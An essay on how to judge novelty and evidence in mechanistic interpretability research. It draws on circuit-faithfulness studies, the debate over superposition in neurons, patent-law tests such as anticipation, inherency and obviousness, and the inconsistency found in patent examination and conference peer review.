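Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could do this task alone with perfect accuracy. From these they derived 25 different logic-gate explanations, each of which fitted the activations exactly.

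They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched them. The first algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The intermediate steps differ, since when both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's "at least one" step gives 1, while both steps of the second give 0. Méloux and colleagues swapped activations between runs to find groups of neurons that behaved like these steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

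A research team that found any one of these could have reported a perfect score. The network is tiny and has only four basic inputs, so testing it on them rules out few candidates. A task with thousands of different prompts would rule out more, but a language model also contains vastly more possible circuits, too many for anyone to list.

Redundancy is one cause of the trouble, since a network may have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. If a researcher disables one, another may compensate, making the first look irrelevant. An old account and a new one can therefore both be right about the same network. To check, a researcher can disable each pathway alone and then both together. If the behaviour stops only when both are disabled, the most likely explanation is that both pathways exist, and the new paper has added a mechanism without refuting the old one.

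### A score that prefers the worse circuit

In larger models, researchers choose between circuits using a score called faithfulness. They keep the circuit's connections, replace the signals on all other connections, and measure how close the output stays to that of the intact model. But the replacements also feed into the circuit, so it receives inputs it would never normally get. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the score a bad way to choose between circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*.

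They used 14 tasks. In four, such as completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17…" with a later year, earlier researchers had traced a circuit by hand in a pretrained language model. The other ten came from small networks built with a known mechanism. For each task they made altered circuits by swapping some original components for others, so that every pair they compared had the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts and counted how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 different prompts. They call it misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score matches fewer of the model's answers.

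When replacement signals came from other prompts, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the four language-model tasks. On the year task, replacing signals with zeros raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit ranked higher matched 25.5 percentage points fewer answers on average. In one of the synthetic networks, the score with zeros misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered circuit, by an average of 61 points.

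Circuits found by four automatic search methods were also misranked, in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs even under the milder replacement. Geng and colleagues then took 100 persistent cases and restored some of the signals from the intact model. This reversed 96 of them, which is good evidence that the unnatural inputs contribute to the errors. Because they had selected those cases, the 96% doesn't apply to misranking in general. Their reference measure is also imperfect, since it too runs each circuit with replaced signals. It counts matching answers, while the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions, so the two would sometimes disagree even if nothing were wrong.

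"Remove everything outside the circuit" covers several interventions, and the criterion's P(*y* | do(*i*)) can differ greatly between them. A team that claims a new circuit beats an old one should say what it replaced the removed signals with, and show that the new circuit still ranks higher with a different replacement.

### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

The largest recent test of a mechanism claim concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic demonstrated this in toy networks in 2022. Nobody disputes that result, but researchers disagree about whether superposition also explains why neurons in real networks respond to unrelated things.

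The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, not the observation itself. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the observer doesn't know. A comment under the post gives the example of entropy, which rises when two gases mix and in many other situations. A neuron that tracked entropy would seem to respond to unrelated things if the observer had never heard of the concept.

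In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most of the classic examples were misreadings. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, had helped produce those examples. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in an odd combination of neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure.

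His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from its old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in InceptionV1, is known for responding to both cats and cars, and it detects a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report.

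The two explanations make different predictions, so the criterion applies:

| Test | Superposition in neurons | Recursive generalization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller network | More unrelated concepts share neurons, or the network drops some | Each neuron covers a broader concept | Broader concepts, in versions of InceptionV1 (Cammarata) |
| Look for later neurons that recover a spread-out feature | They exist | Nothing needs to recover it | None found for the car circuit (Cammarata) |
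| Follow a neuron through training | It can pick up unrelated jobs | New jobs grow from old ones | Growth from old jobs, in the neurons he followed (Cammarata) |
| Examine what a neuron adds to the output | Often two unrelated concepts at once | Usually one concept or related ones | Two unrelated ones in about 1% of cases or fewer (Shone and Dunlap) |

For the first test, Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He also made ordinary improvements to the model's architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none. This is strong evidence that a network of that size doesn't need to mix unrelated concepts, but weaker evidence about why the original network mixed them, since the improvements could have removed the pressure that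 caused superposition. Cammarata partly addressed this by retraining the original design and tracking the neurons that were hardest to interpret, which expanded to respond to related concepts.

Raters can interpret "related" loosely, though. Someone who knows how a neuron developed can connect "iy" with "do it yourself", but someone who knows only the two phrases might not, and hindsight makes a connection easy to find. A judge could check for this by having raters also assess fake neurons, each made by combining examples from two real neurons chosen at random. If raters find a common theme in half of the fakes, their verdicts on the real neurons are much weaker evidence.

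### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes the same argument about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, his team looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles. They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

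In November, his colleagues gave firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a study of a newer Qwen model. They named and then tested three ways their claim could fail: neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs, or no description might predict when they fire. The team found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that greatly outweighed the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy.

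Random text makes for an easy comparison, because it seldom contains anything close to what the neuron detects. In a harder test from the same study, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its activations, token by token, where the neuron fires strongly. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

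*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the model's prediction. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

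A standard MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, and its activation sets only the amount and the sign. If two unrelated concepts shared the neuron, it would tend to add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The low rate is therefore evidence against heavy sharing. But if 1,000 neurons matter for a token, even a 1% rate amounts to ten neurons. Shone and Dunlap interpret the outputs with the Jacobian lens, so their result is only as reliable as that tool.

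### What the critics dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarizes three sceptical replies to Cammarata that MIT Technology Review collected. Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the best models' internals are understood, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. All three replies came before the November studies, which answer part of Potts's complaint. Hilton's point still holds, because someone can describe every neuron without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer together. As reported, none of the three defends superposition itself.

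A later critique, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested the claim that few neurons matter at a time. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. The Goodfire model had needed only 7.8% of the neurons in the parts that the study pruned, but that model sends each token through a few specialized subnetworks, and the study left one always-active subnetwork intact. These results show that the most favourable figure, 7.8%, doesn't carry over to ordinary models, but they provide little evidence about whether unrelated concepts share a neuron.

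Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors's main reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the need for compression is far greater in the residual stream.

Some arithmetic supports this division. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the residual stream has 4,096 entries, while a single MLP layer has 14,336 neurons that all write into it. At most 4,096 directions in the stream can be perpendicular to one another. If more than 4,096 neurons each add a distinct concept along a separate direction, some of those directions must overlap, which is superposition. Clean neurons in the MLP layer would then be evidence for superposition in the residual stream.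 This argument assumes that a direction stands for a concept, and Hewitt's experiments are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

On the evidence available in late 2026, superposition is probably a poor explanation for most polysemantic neurons, but it is still a good candidate for how the residual stream holds so much information. Most of the evidence against it in neurons comes from Goodfire and one Anthropic study, so independent teams still need to repeat the tests.

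### Old ideas that may be true

Whether an account of superposition is correct has almost no bearing on whether it was new. The 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues would anticipate the general idea whether or not real neurons work that way. Anthropic's calculation of when a toy network starts to share dimensions was new in 2022 and is true of toy networks, so it would still be a discovery even if no language model had polysemantic neurons.

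Cammarata's own explanation, recursive generalization, is not new either. He traces it to what he calls a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote, a year before the toy models. Working directly with neurons also has a recent precedent. In January 2026, Aryaman Arora (not the Arora of 2016), Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. The new elements in Cammarata's essay are the reinterpretation of the car circuit and the retrained versions of InceptionV1.

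Whether an idea is true and whether it is new are separate questions. A judge who confused them might credit Cammarata in 2026 with an idea from 2021 because it was true, or prefer superposition's results to an explanation already in print because they were newer. The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, whose best-known justification was that networks store concepts in superposition. If MLP neurons turn out to be clean, researchers will have less reason to use the method on those neurons, but that won't change how new it was in 2023.

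## Where patent doctrine does not fit scientific discovery

Patent law does not protect discoveries, so an examiner who received an application for the induction head might never search for earlier work. Under paragraph 2(a) of *Article 52 Patentable inventions* in the European Patent Convention, "discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods" do not count as inventions. Paragraph 3 limits this exclusion to discoveries "as such", so a device that uses a discovery can still qualify.

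### Discoveries and their uses

*Discoveries*, a page in the EPO's guidelines for examiners, gives the example of someone who finds that a known material can withstand mechanical shock. That finding is a mere discovery, but a railway sleeper made from the material could be patented. The rule covers new properties of any "known material or article", so it applies to neural networks even though people build them. A researcher who finds the attention heads that let a model continue "ABAB" has found a new property of a known article. A monitor that reads those heads and stops the model when it gets stuck repeating itself would correspond to the railway sleeper.

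Discoveries are excluded from patents whether or not they are true. According to the EPO's *Discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods*, the excluded activities are abstract and intellectual and don't aim at a direct technical result. In a case summarized in xepc.eu's *CLR I A 2.2.1 Discoveries and scientific theories*, an applicant claimed to have found an unknown magnetic force that refuted relativity and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The board said it could not judge the physics and refused a patent because it found no technical teaching.

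The American statute offers a patent to whoever "invents or discovers" something new and useful, but courts have added an exception for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mayo Collaborative Services v. Prometheus Laboratories, Inc.* (2012) concerned patents on dosing thiopurines, which are drugs for autoimmune diseases such as Crohn's disease. Scientists already knew that the blood level of one breakdown product was related to whether a dose was too weak or too toxic, but they didn't know the exact levels. According to the patents, the dose was probably too low if the level was below about 230 picomoles per 800 million red blood cells, and probably too high if it was above about 400. A typical claim covered giving the drug, measuring the level and treating those two numbers as signs that the dose needed changing.

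The Court held that the thiopurine claim was not patentable, because the numbers described a law of nature and doctors were already giving the drug and measuring the levels. It reasoned that Einstein could not have patented E = mc² by telling particle accelerator operators to use it. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case about a process for moulding rubber, which used a known equation to keep recalculating the curing time and opened the press automatically at the right moment. That process was patentable because its other steps turned the equation into a working application. Many interpretability results have the same form as the thiopurine claim. Researchers run the model, measure the activation along some direction, and treat a value above a threshold as a sign of deception.

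A year later the Court decided *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*. Myriad had located two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, whose mutations can raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from 12 or 13% to between 50% and 80%. Each gene is about 80,000 nucleotides long, in a chromosome of 80 million or more. The Court held that even a brilliant discovery that took great effort is not patentable for those reasons alone, and that Myriad could not patent the genes because it had found them rather than created them. It did allow claims to cDNA, a laboratory-made version of a gene without the parts that don't code for protein. It also noted that the case did not involve a new method of manipulating genes or a new application of knowing where they are.

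In *Mayo*, the Court justified excluding laws of nature from patents on the grounds that they are basic tools of research and that a monopoly on one might hold back more innovation than it encouraged. A research team that wants recognition for a discovery isn't asking for a monopoly, so this reason doesn't apply. A judge of research can drop the exclusion without affecting the other tests, because the American patent statute puts eligibility, novelty and obviousness in separate sections. In *Myriad*, for example, the Court found cDNA eligible without deciding whether it was new or obvious.

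### Properties that nobody had noticed

Another mismatch is harder to remove because it is part of the novelty test. Under that test, a known thing does not become new when someone notices an inherent property, meaning one it always had.

In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), the inventors had found that titanium containing a little nickel and molybdenum resists corrosion in hot brine, and they claimed the alloy. A 1970 Russian article had already plotted a data point for an alloy within the claimed range, though it didn't mention corrosion. The Federal Circuit held that the alloy was not new, because the inventors had only discovered one of its properties.

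The *Cruciferous Sprout* litigation (2002) concerned patents on ways of growing and harvesting young broccoli and cauliflower sprouts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found that these sprouts are rich in substances that help the body deal with carcinogens, but people had been growing and eating them for decades. The Federal Circuit held that recognizing why the sprouts were healthy did not make the sprouts or the way of growing them new.

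The court extended the principle in *Schering v. Geneva* (2003). Schering had an early patent on the allergy drug loratadine and a later one on a substance the body makes from the drug. A reader could not have learned from the early patent that this substance existed. The court still held that the early patent anticipated the later claim, because patients who took the drug necessarily produced the substance. It added that Schering might have been able to patent the substance in a pure and isolated form.

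European patent boards distinguish between explaining a known effect and finding a new one. T 254/93 concerned a skin treatment that combined a corticosteroid with a vitamin A derivative. The applicant had worked out that the derivative prevented the skin from thinning, but practitioners already knew that the combination had the desired effect. The board held that explaining a known effect does not make a known treatment new.

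In G 2/88, by contrast, Mobil had found that an oil additive known for preventing rust also reduced friction. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest board, held that using the additive to reduce friction could be new if nobody had made that effect public. Everyone who had used the additive against rust had also reduced friction, so the claim would probably have failed under the reasoning of the sprout case. xepc.eu's *CLR I C 4.4 Taking intrinsic features into account* explains that whether an earlier text made an unmentioned effect available to the public is a question of fact in each case.

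Most mechanism claims in interpretability resemble the one in T 254/93. Researchers knew that language models continue repeated sequences before anyone described induction heads, so the account of those heads explained a known effect. It would get no credit under patent law, although explaining known effects is a large part of science. The rule is still useful against one kind of overclaiming, because explaining a technique does not make someone its inventor. For example, Schouten and Bloem learned a good deal about why contrast-consistent search works, but Burns and colleagues invented the method. A finding closer to G 2/88 is that sparse autoencoders, which researchers had used to study a model's activations, can also generate hypotheses about why some headlines are more popular.

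### Mechanisms in public weights

The law is even stricter for products that anyone can get. Under the EPO's *G 1/92* (1993), the internal structure of a product on the market is prior art if a skilled person could analyse and reproduce it, whether or not anyone had a reason to analyse it.

The EPO's *G 1/23* (2025) removed the requirement that others be able to reproduce a product before it counts as prior art. The case concerned whether a commercial polymer was prior art against a patent on solar cell materials. The manufacturer kept its production method secret, and the patent owner argued that a material nobody else could make was not prior art. The Enlarged Board reasoned that every product ultimately depends on materials nobody can build from scratch, such as chemical elements, so applying this rule consistently would absurdly leave no prior art at all. It held that all the properties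 someone could have analysed became public with the product, even if nobody ever analysed them, and compared them to a library publication that nobody has ever borrowed.

Procter & Gamble lost a patent under this rule in the EPO's *T 2048/23* (2025). The company had defined a new ratio for adult incontinence underwear, product length divided by width at the hip, and claimed a set of sizes in which the ratio fell as the sizes grew. Its application listed measurements of underwear already on sale, including two sizes between which the ratio fell from 1.355 to 1.324. The board held that these were intrinsic properties of the products and therefore public, even if nobody had measured them publicly.

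A language model with downloadable weights is easier to analyse than a polymer, because everyone who downloads it has an exact copy of those weights. OpenAI published the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model in February 2019. In 2023 Michael Hanna and colleagues traced the circuit it uses to complete a range of dates with a later year. The circuit had been in the published weights for four years, and researchers had been publishing ways to swap activations since 2020. By the reasoning of *G 1/23*, the circuit was already prior art when Hanna's team found it. A claim to a regularity across several public models would also fail, as Procter & Gamble's claim about a trend across several products did.

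A few findings would still count as new under patent doctrine. Outsiders can't analyse the weights of a closed model, so a mechanism that Anthropic found inside Claude could qualify while the same mechanism in an open model did not. A rule for judging science shouldn't favour a finding because the model's weights are secret.

A finding might also stay outside the prior art if detecting it required a new tool. The Enlarged Board included the results of an analysis in the prior art at least where the method of analysis was already known. Just Patent Law's *T 2048/23* (2026), a blog post on the underwear case, raises the question of what would happen if an inventor built an instrument that measured something no earlier instrument could. The board in that case did not need to answer this question, because anyone can measure length and width. If the lack of a tool does protect novelty, the protection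 ends when somebody publishes the tool. Everything that sparse autoencoders could reveal in open models would then have become prior art soon after the first papers described how to train them, before anyone had looked for it.

*G 1/92* also exempts "extrinsic characteristics", which appear only when someone exposes a product to specifically chosen outside conditions. This exemption might cover a new way of steering a model, but probably not the circuit behind its behaviour. The Board's examples of extrinsic characteristics are new uses, such as giving a known substance as a medicine. A lawyer could argue that activation patching results are extrinsic too, because they depend on chosen prompts and interventions. But a chemist also has to add reagents to a sample to determine its composition, and the Board treats composition as part of the product.

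Under the patent rule, almost nothing that interpretability researchers found in open models would count as a discovery. Their tools would still count as new, because the tools are not in the weights.

### Comparing with what was known

The remedy is to compare a finding with what people knew and not with what existed. Let $A_t$ be everything that somebody could have found out by date $t$ by analysing public products with public methods, and let $K_t$ be everything that somebody had publicly stated by then. For a finding $f$, the two rules are

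$$\text{patent rule: } f \notin A_t \cup K_t \qquad\qquad \text{research rule: } f \notin K_t$$

The year circuit was in $A_t$ by 2023, but no one has shown that it was in $K_t$, so the finding was new even though the circuit already existed.

This rule treats the unread library book and the unanalysed product differently. The book's author knew what was in it, and anyone else could learn it by reading. Nobody had written down how GPT-2 compares years, and anyone who downloaded the model would have had to do the research to find out. Myriad's genes had likewise been in human cells all along, but locating them was still a discovery.

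Machine-written catalogues are a borderline case. In 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. If one of them correctly describes a neuron, a later paper can't claim that description as new. A table of the neuron's raw activations would not rule out the claim, because the reader would still have to find the pattern.

The research rule lets in many trivial findings. If somebody runs a standard tool on a newly released open model and finds the expected features, the result is new because nobody had stated it before. Whether it is trivial is a question for the obviousness test. Klarquist quotes a 2024 decision on a drug, which described the difference from earlier work as "nothing more than the performance of routine characterization" of crystal forms that a known process produced. Much cataloguing of features in new models should be judged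 obvious for the same reason.

### Credit and monopoly

A patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention. In *Mayo*, which went to the Supreme Court, the Mayo Clinic had announced its own test with an upper limit of 450, while the patent's limit was 400. The trial court thought the difference was too small to matter. It also thought a doctor could infringe the patent by using the test, even without changing the patient's treatment. Because a mistakenly granted patent can do that much harm, the law has good reason to be strict about small advances.

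Recognition for a discovery, unlike a patent, doesn't stop anyone from using it. Mistaking an old idea for a new one mainly harms the earlier researchers who lose credit, as Vig and colleagues did for activation patching, and a published correction would undo much of the harm. Researchers can also share recognition, whereas two rival applicants can't each obtain a separate patent on the same invention. Two groups reported in October 2023 that a single vector can carry a task, and both deserve credit.

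A patent claim is also either valid or invalid. Owners therefore offer narrower versions in case the first one fails. Procter & Gamble offered fourteen and lost on all of them. Someone judging research can assess each element separately and call an element partly new. The toy models paper mixed old, new and partly new elements, so calling the whole paper either "old" or "new" would be misleading.

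### Results that add no new element

A successful replication has no value under the test for anticipation because it repeats an earlier claim. The same is true of the first rigorous test of an old conjecture if the claim is the conjecture. For instance, the 2021 paper that described recursive generalization would anticipate the idea whether or not Cammarata's 2026 experiments supported it.

Work that tests a conjecture without adding an element to it can still change what people have reason to believe. Suppose researchers give a conjecture a 30% chance of being true, and a test comes out positive 90% of the time if it is true and 15% of the time if it is false. A positive result raises the probability to 72%. If a second, independent team repeats the test and gets the same result, the probability rises to about 94%, which is high enough for other researchers to rely on the conjecture.

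Work that unifies existing methods does badly under patent tests for a different reason. In 2025 Atticus Geiger and colleagues used causal abstraction to describe activation patching, causal mediation analysis, causal scrubbing and several other methods in one mathematical language. A judge filling in a claim chart would find most of those methods in earlier papers. The relations between the methods are new, but the judge might easily leave them out of the chart or dismiss them as relabeling. The fair test is whether the common language lets someone derive a result or spot a duplicate that was hidden when the methods were described separately.

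A judge should record novelty and evidential value separately for these kinds of work, because a paper can score zero on one and high on the other.

### A field without a textbook

Patent law assumes that skilled practitioners share basic knowledge, which they use to interpret what they read and fill in gaps. In *G 1/23*, the EPO describes this as knowledge that every skilled person in the field has and that is neither highly specialized nor cutting-edge. It usually comes from textbooks, handbooks and university courses.

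Interpretability has little settled knowledge that a judge can assume a practitioner has. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the mechanistic branch "pre-paradigmatic" because several foundational problems are still open. Even widely held beliefs can change quickly. In 2024 many circuits researchers took it for granted that superposition explained why neurons respond to unrelated things. Evidence that neurons are mostly clean looks surprising if a judge includes that belief in the practitioner's basic knowledge, and much less surprising if the judge leaves it out because the evidence for it was thin. The judge should say which beliefs the practitioner is assumed to hold, and preferably test the verdict under both assumptions.

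Williams and colleagues also argue that a network may have no single correct division into parts. In biology, one researcher may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both accounts can be right. Likewise, one paper may explain a model's behaviour by its attention heads and a later one by individual neurons. The earlier paper doesn't disclose the finer account, but the two accounts may be compatible. Anyone who compares them in a claim chart without considering the level of description will count them as rival mechanisms.

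### Using the tests without the legal consequences

A sceptic could reasonably ask what patent law still contributes after so many changes. The adapted tests drop the exclusion of discoveries, give inherency much less weight and need a separate score for replication. The rest is close to what a careful reviewer already does: restate the claim, find the closest earlier source, compare the two and ask how large the step was.

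A reviewer who already works that way will gain little from the patent tests, but public arguments about renaming often skip those steps, as Casper's mostly did in 2023. Under the tests, anyone who calls a finding an old idea renamed has to name one earlier paper that contains the whole finding, or concede that it was new and argue that it was obvious. The defender has to identify an element that the earlier paper lacks, and can't rely on the new name or on how hard the work was. Outsiders can check the evidence that could refute either side, and the tests don't require anyone to own the result.

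In patent law, an anticipated claim fails, so calling a paper "anticipated" can sound like a dismissal. A judge of research should instead name the element that was already public and the source that disclosed it, then state what the paper added, including any evidence.

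## What failures of the patent system warn against

Patent offices have applied these tests for generations and still make mistakes, some of them famous. Most of the causes have little to do with patents, so someone judging research could easily make the same mistakes.

### Nineteen hours

An American patent examiner spends about 19 hours on the average application, including reading it, searching for earlier work, writing any rejection and answering the applicant's arguments. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), studied what happens when examiners get less time. The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion to a higher pay grade. For applications in artificial intelligence, which it counts among the most complex fields, it allows 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study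 and 23.4 at the highest.

The study followed roughly 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions. As the time examiners had for each application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis handled experience. Obviousness rejections, which take the longest to write, made up a smaller share of all rejections. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Patents granted by examiners at the top grade were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

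Senior examiners also get less supervision, which could explain some of this. But Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rose after the early promotions too, when supervision doesn't formally change. They calculated that giving every examiner as much time as the lowest grade gets would cut the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. They later put the effect of doubling examination time at 19 points, according to a critical trade-press report, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

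When a patent examiner runs short of time, the applicant benefits, because under American law an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. Research papers have no such protection. A hurried reviewer can write "limited novelty" without naming a source, or can accept a renamed idea as new without searching for earlier work. A judge who runs out of time should therefore record "not determined" instead of calling the finding new or old.

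Estimating the work beforehand also helps. The chart for the toy models paper compared seven elements with four bodies of earlier work. At 20 minutes each, those 28 comparisons would take more than nine hours, not counting the search. A judge with three hours should assess fewer elements and say which ones, because trying to cover all seven usually means skimping on obviousness, as the examiners did.

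### Two panels, two answers

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, describe a growing concern that decisions depend partly on which examiner reviews the application. *Patent Application Outcomes across the Trilateral Patent Offices* notes that most developed countries apply the same criteria through different procedures, so one office may also grant an application that another refuses.

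Economists compared 408,133 inventions, each examined by at least two of the five largest patent offices, and separated two causes of conflicting decisions. They attributed 2% to 15% of an office's grants to a standard lower than other countries'. Japan was the strictest, and the United States and China were the most lenient. Another 2% to 6% of grants were mistakes under the office's own standard.

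In a cleaner experiment in 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). If two committees each accepted papers at random with probability *p*, they would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which gives the third row below.

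| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021 one committee accepted 206 of the papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 papers were accepted by both. Greater selectivity would not have helped, since the committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16.0%. But in 24 cases the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

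These committees were judging overall merit, so the experiment didn't measure how much reviewers disagree about novelty alone. It is still a strong reason not to rely on one person's verdict. Two judges should fill in their claim charts separately, then compare them cell by cell. If one judge overlooked the 2016 paper on word senses, the other can point it out. If one assumed the skilled practitioner was an NLP researcher and the other assumed a mixed team, they applied different standards and should publish both answers.

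### A sandwich, a swing and a click

In 1999 the American patent office granted a patent on a sandwich. Kretchman and Geske, in *Sealed crustless sandwich*, claimed two layers of bread with at least one filling between them, a crimped edge to seal it in, and no crust. The examiner had cited seven earlier patents and a book called *50 Great Sandwiches*.

The food company J.M. Smucker bought the business and accused a small Michigan grocer, Albie's, of infringement. Albie's replied that people in northern Michigan had been eating pasties since the nineteenth century, and that pasties also have crimped edges and no crust. A 1949 patent also turned up. It covered a device that centred a filling, sealed the edges with heat and pressure, and trimmed them. Smucker narrowed its claims to jelly held between two layers of peanut butter. The patent office's appeal board found the new wording too vague,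 and the office cancelled every claim in 2007.

The press mocked the patent, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Can a Sandwich Be Intellectual Property?* cites a writer, Anne Shin, who doubted that it was so absurd. Shin had a point, since Kretchman and Geske explained that a layer of peanut butter on each side stops the jelly from soaking into the bread, and that filling caught in the crimp weakens the seal. But their broadest claim required neither detail. In an interpretability paper, a general claim that is old can likewise obscure a modest result that is new, which is a reason to chart the narrow version too. The examiner also seems to have searched too narrowly among sandwiches, when the more damaging sources concerned pasties and dough.

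The swing patent covered swinging sideways by pulling on one chain and then the other, as Google Patents' *Method of swinging on a swing* shows. That page lists only two earlier documents, an 1881 patent on a swing and a 1995 patent on a door-frame mount. The inventor was five years old, and his father was a patent attorney. After the news spread, the patent office re-examined the patent on its own initiative, according to Mondaq's *patents are for all ages*. *The Five-Year-Old Who Patented Swinging on a Swing* dates the re-examination order to May 2002, six weeks after the grant, and the cancellation of all the claims to July 2003.

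Children had surely swung sideways on swings before someone patented the method, but few people would think of publishing it. Interpretability researchers also use many unpublished methods, such as ways of cleaning activations that colleagues pass on in conversation. A judge should ask several practitioners whether they have already used the supposedly new method, then look for dated evidence in old code and chat logs.

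Amazon's one-click patent, also from 1999, is a harder case. It let returning customers buy something with a single action, using payment details they had already entered. Amazon sued Barnes & Noble within weeks and won a temporary order against its rival's version, but an appeals court lifted the order because it had serious doubts about the patent's validity. The companies settled in 2002. In 2006 Peter Calveley, an actor from New Zealand, asked the US patent office to re-examine the patent, citing an earlier e-commerce patent and an electronic cash system. Amazon limited its broadest claims to shopping-cart systems, and the office approved the amended patent in 2010. The European Patent Office refused to patent one-click ordering because it considered the idea obvious.

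A better search helped narrow the American patent, but the main dispute was about reasoning. Shops had long let regular customers charge purchases to an account, so critics saw the patent as a familiar practice moved to the web. Many interpretability papers similarly apply a known technique to a language model for the first time. The judge should ask what difficulty the new setting created and whether the paper solved it. Sparse autoencoders addressed a real difficulty, but Ng's lecture notes already described the solution.

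### Where does a feature end?

James Bessen and Michael Meurer argued in *Patent Failure* (2008) that many patents work badly as property because their boundaries are unclear. A chemical formula shows fairly exactly which molecules a patent covers, but software patents tend to use much vaguer language. They cite a 1985 patent on a system for copying music and other information onto physical media in shops. A later owner asserted it against companies that sold things over the internet, and a trial court and an appeals court read its key phrases differently. Bessen and Meurer estimated that by the late 1990s, patents outside chemicals and pharmaceuticals were costing American public companies more in litigation than the patents earned.

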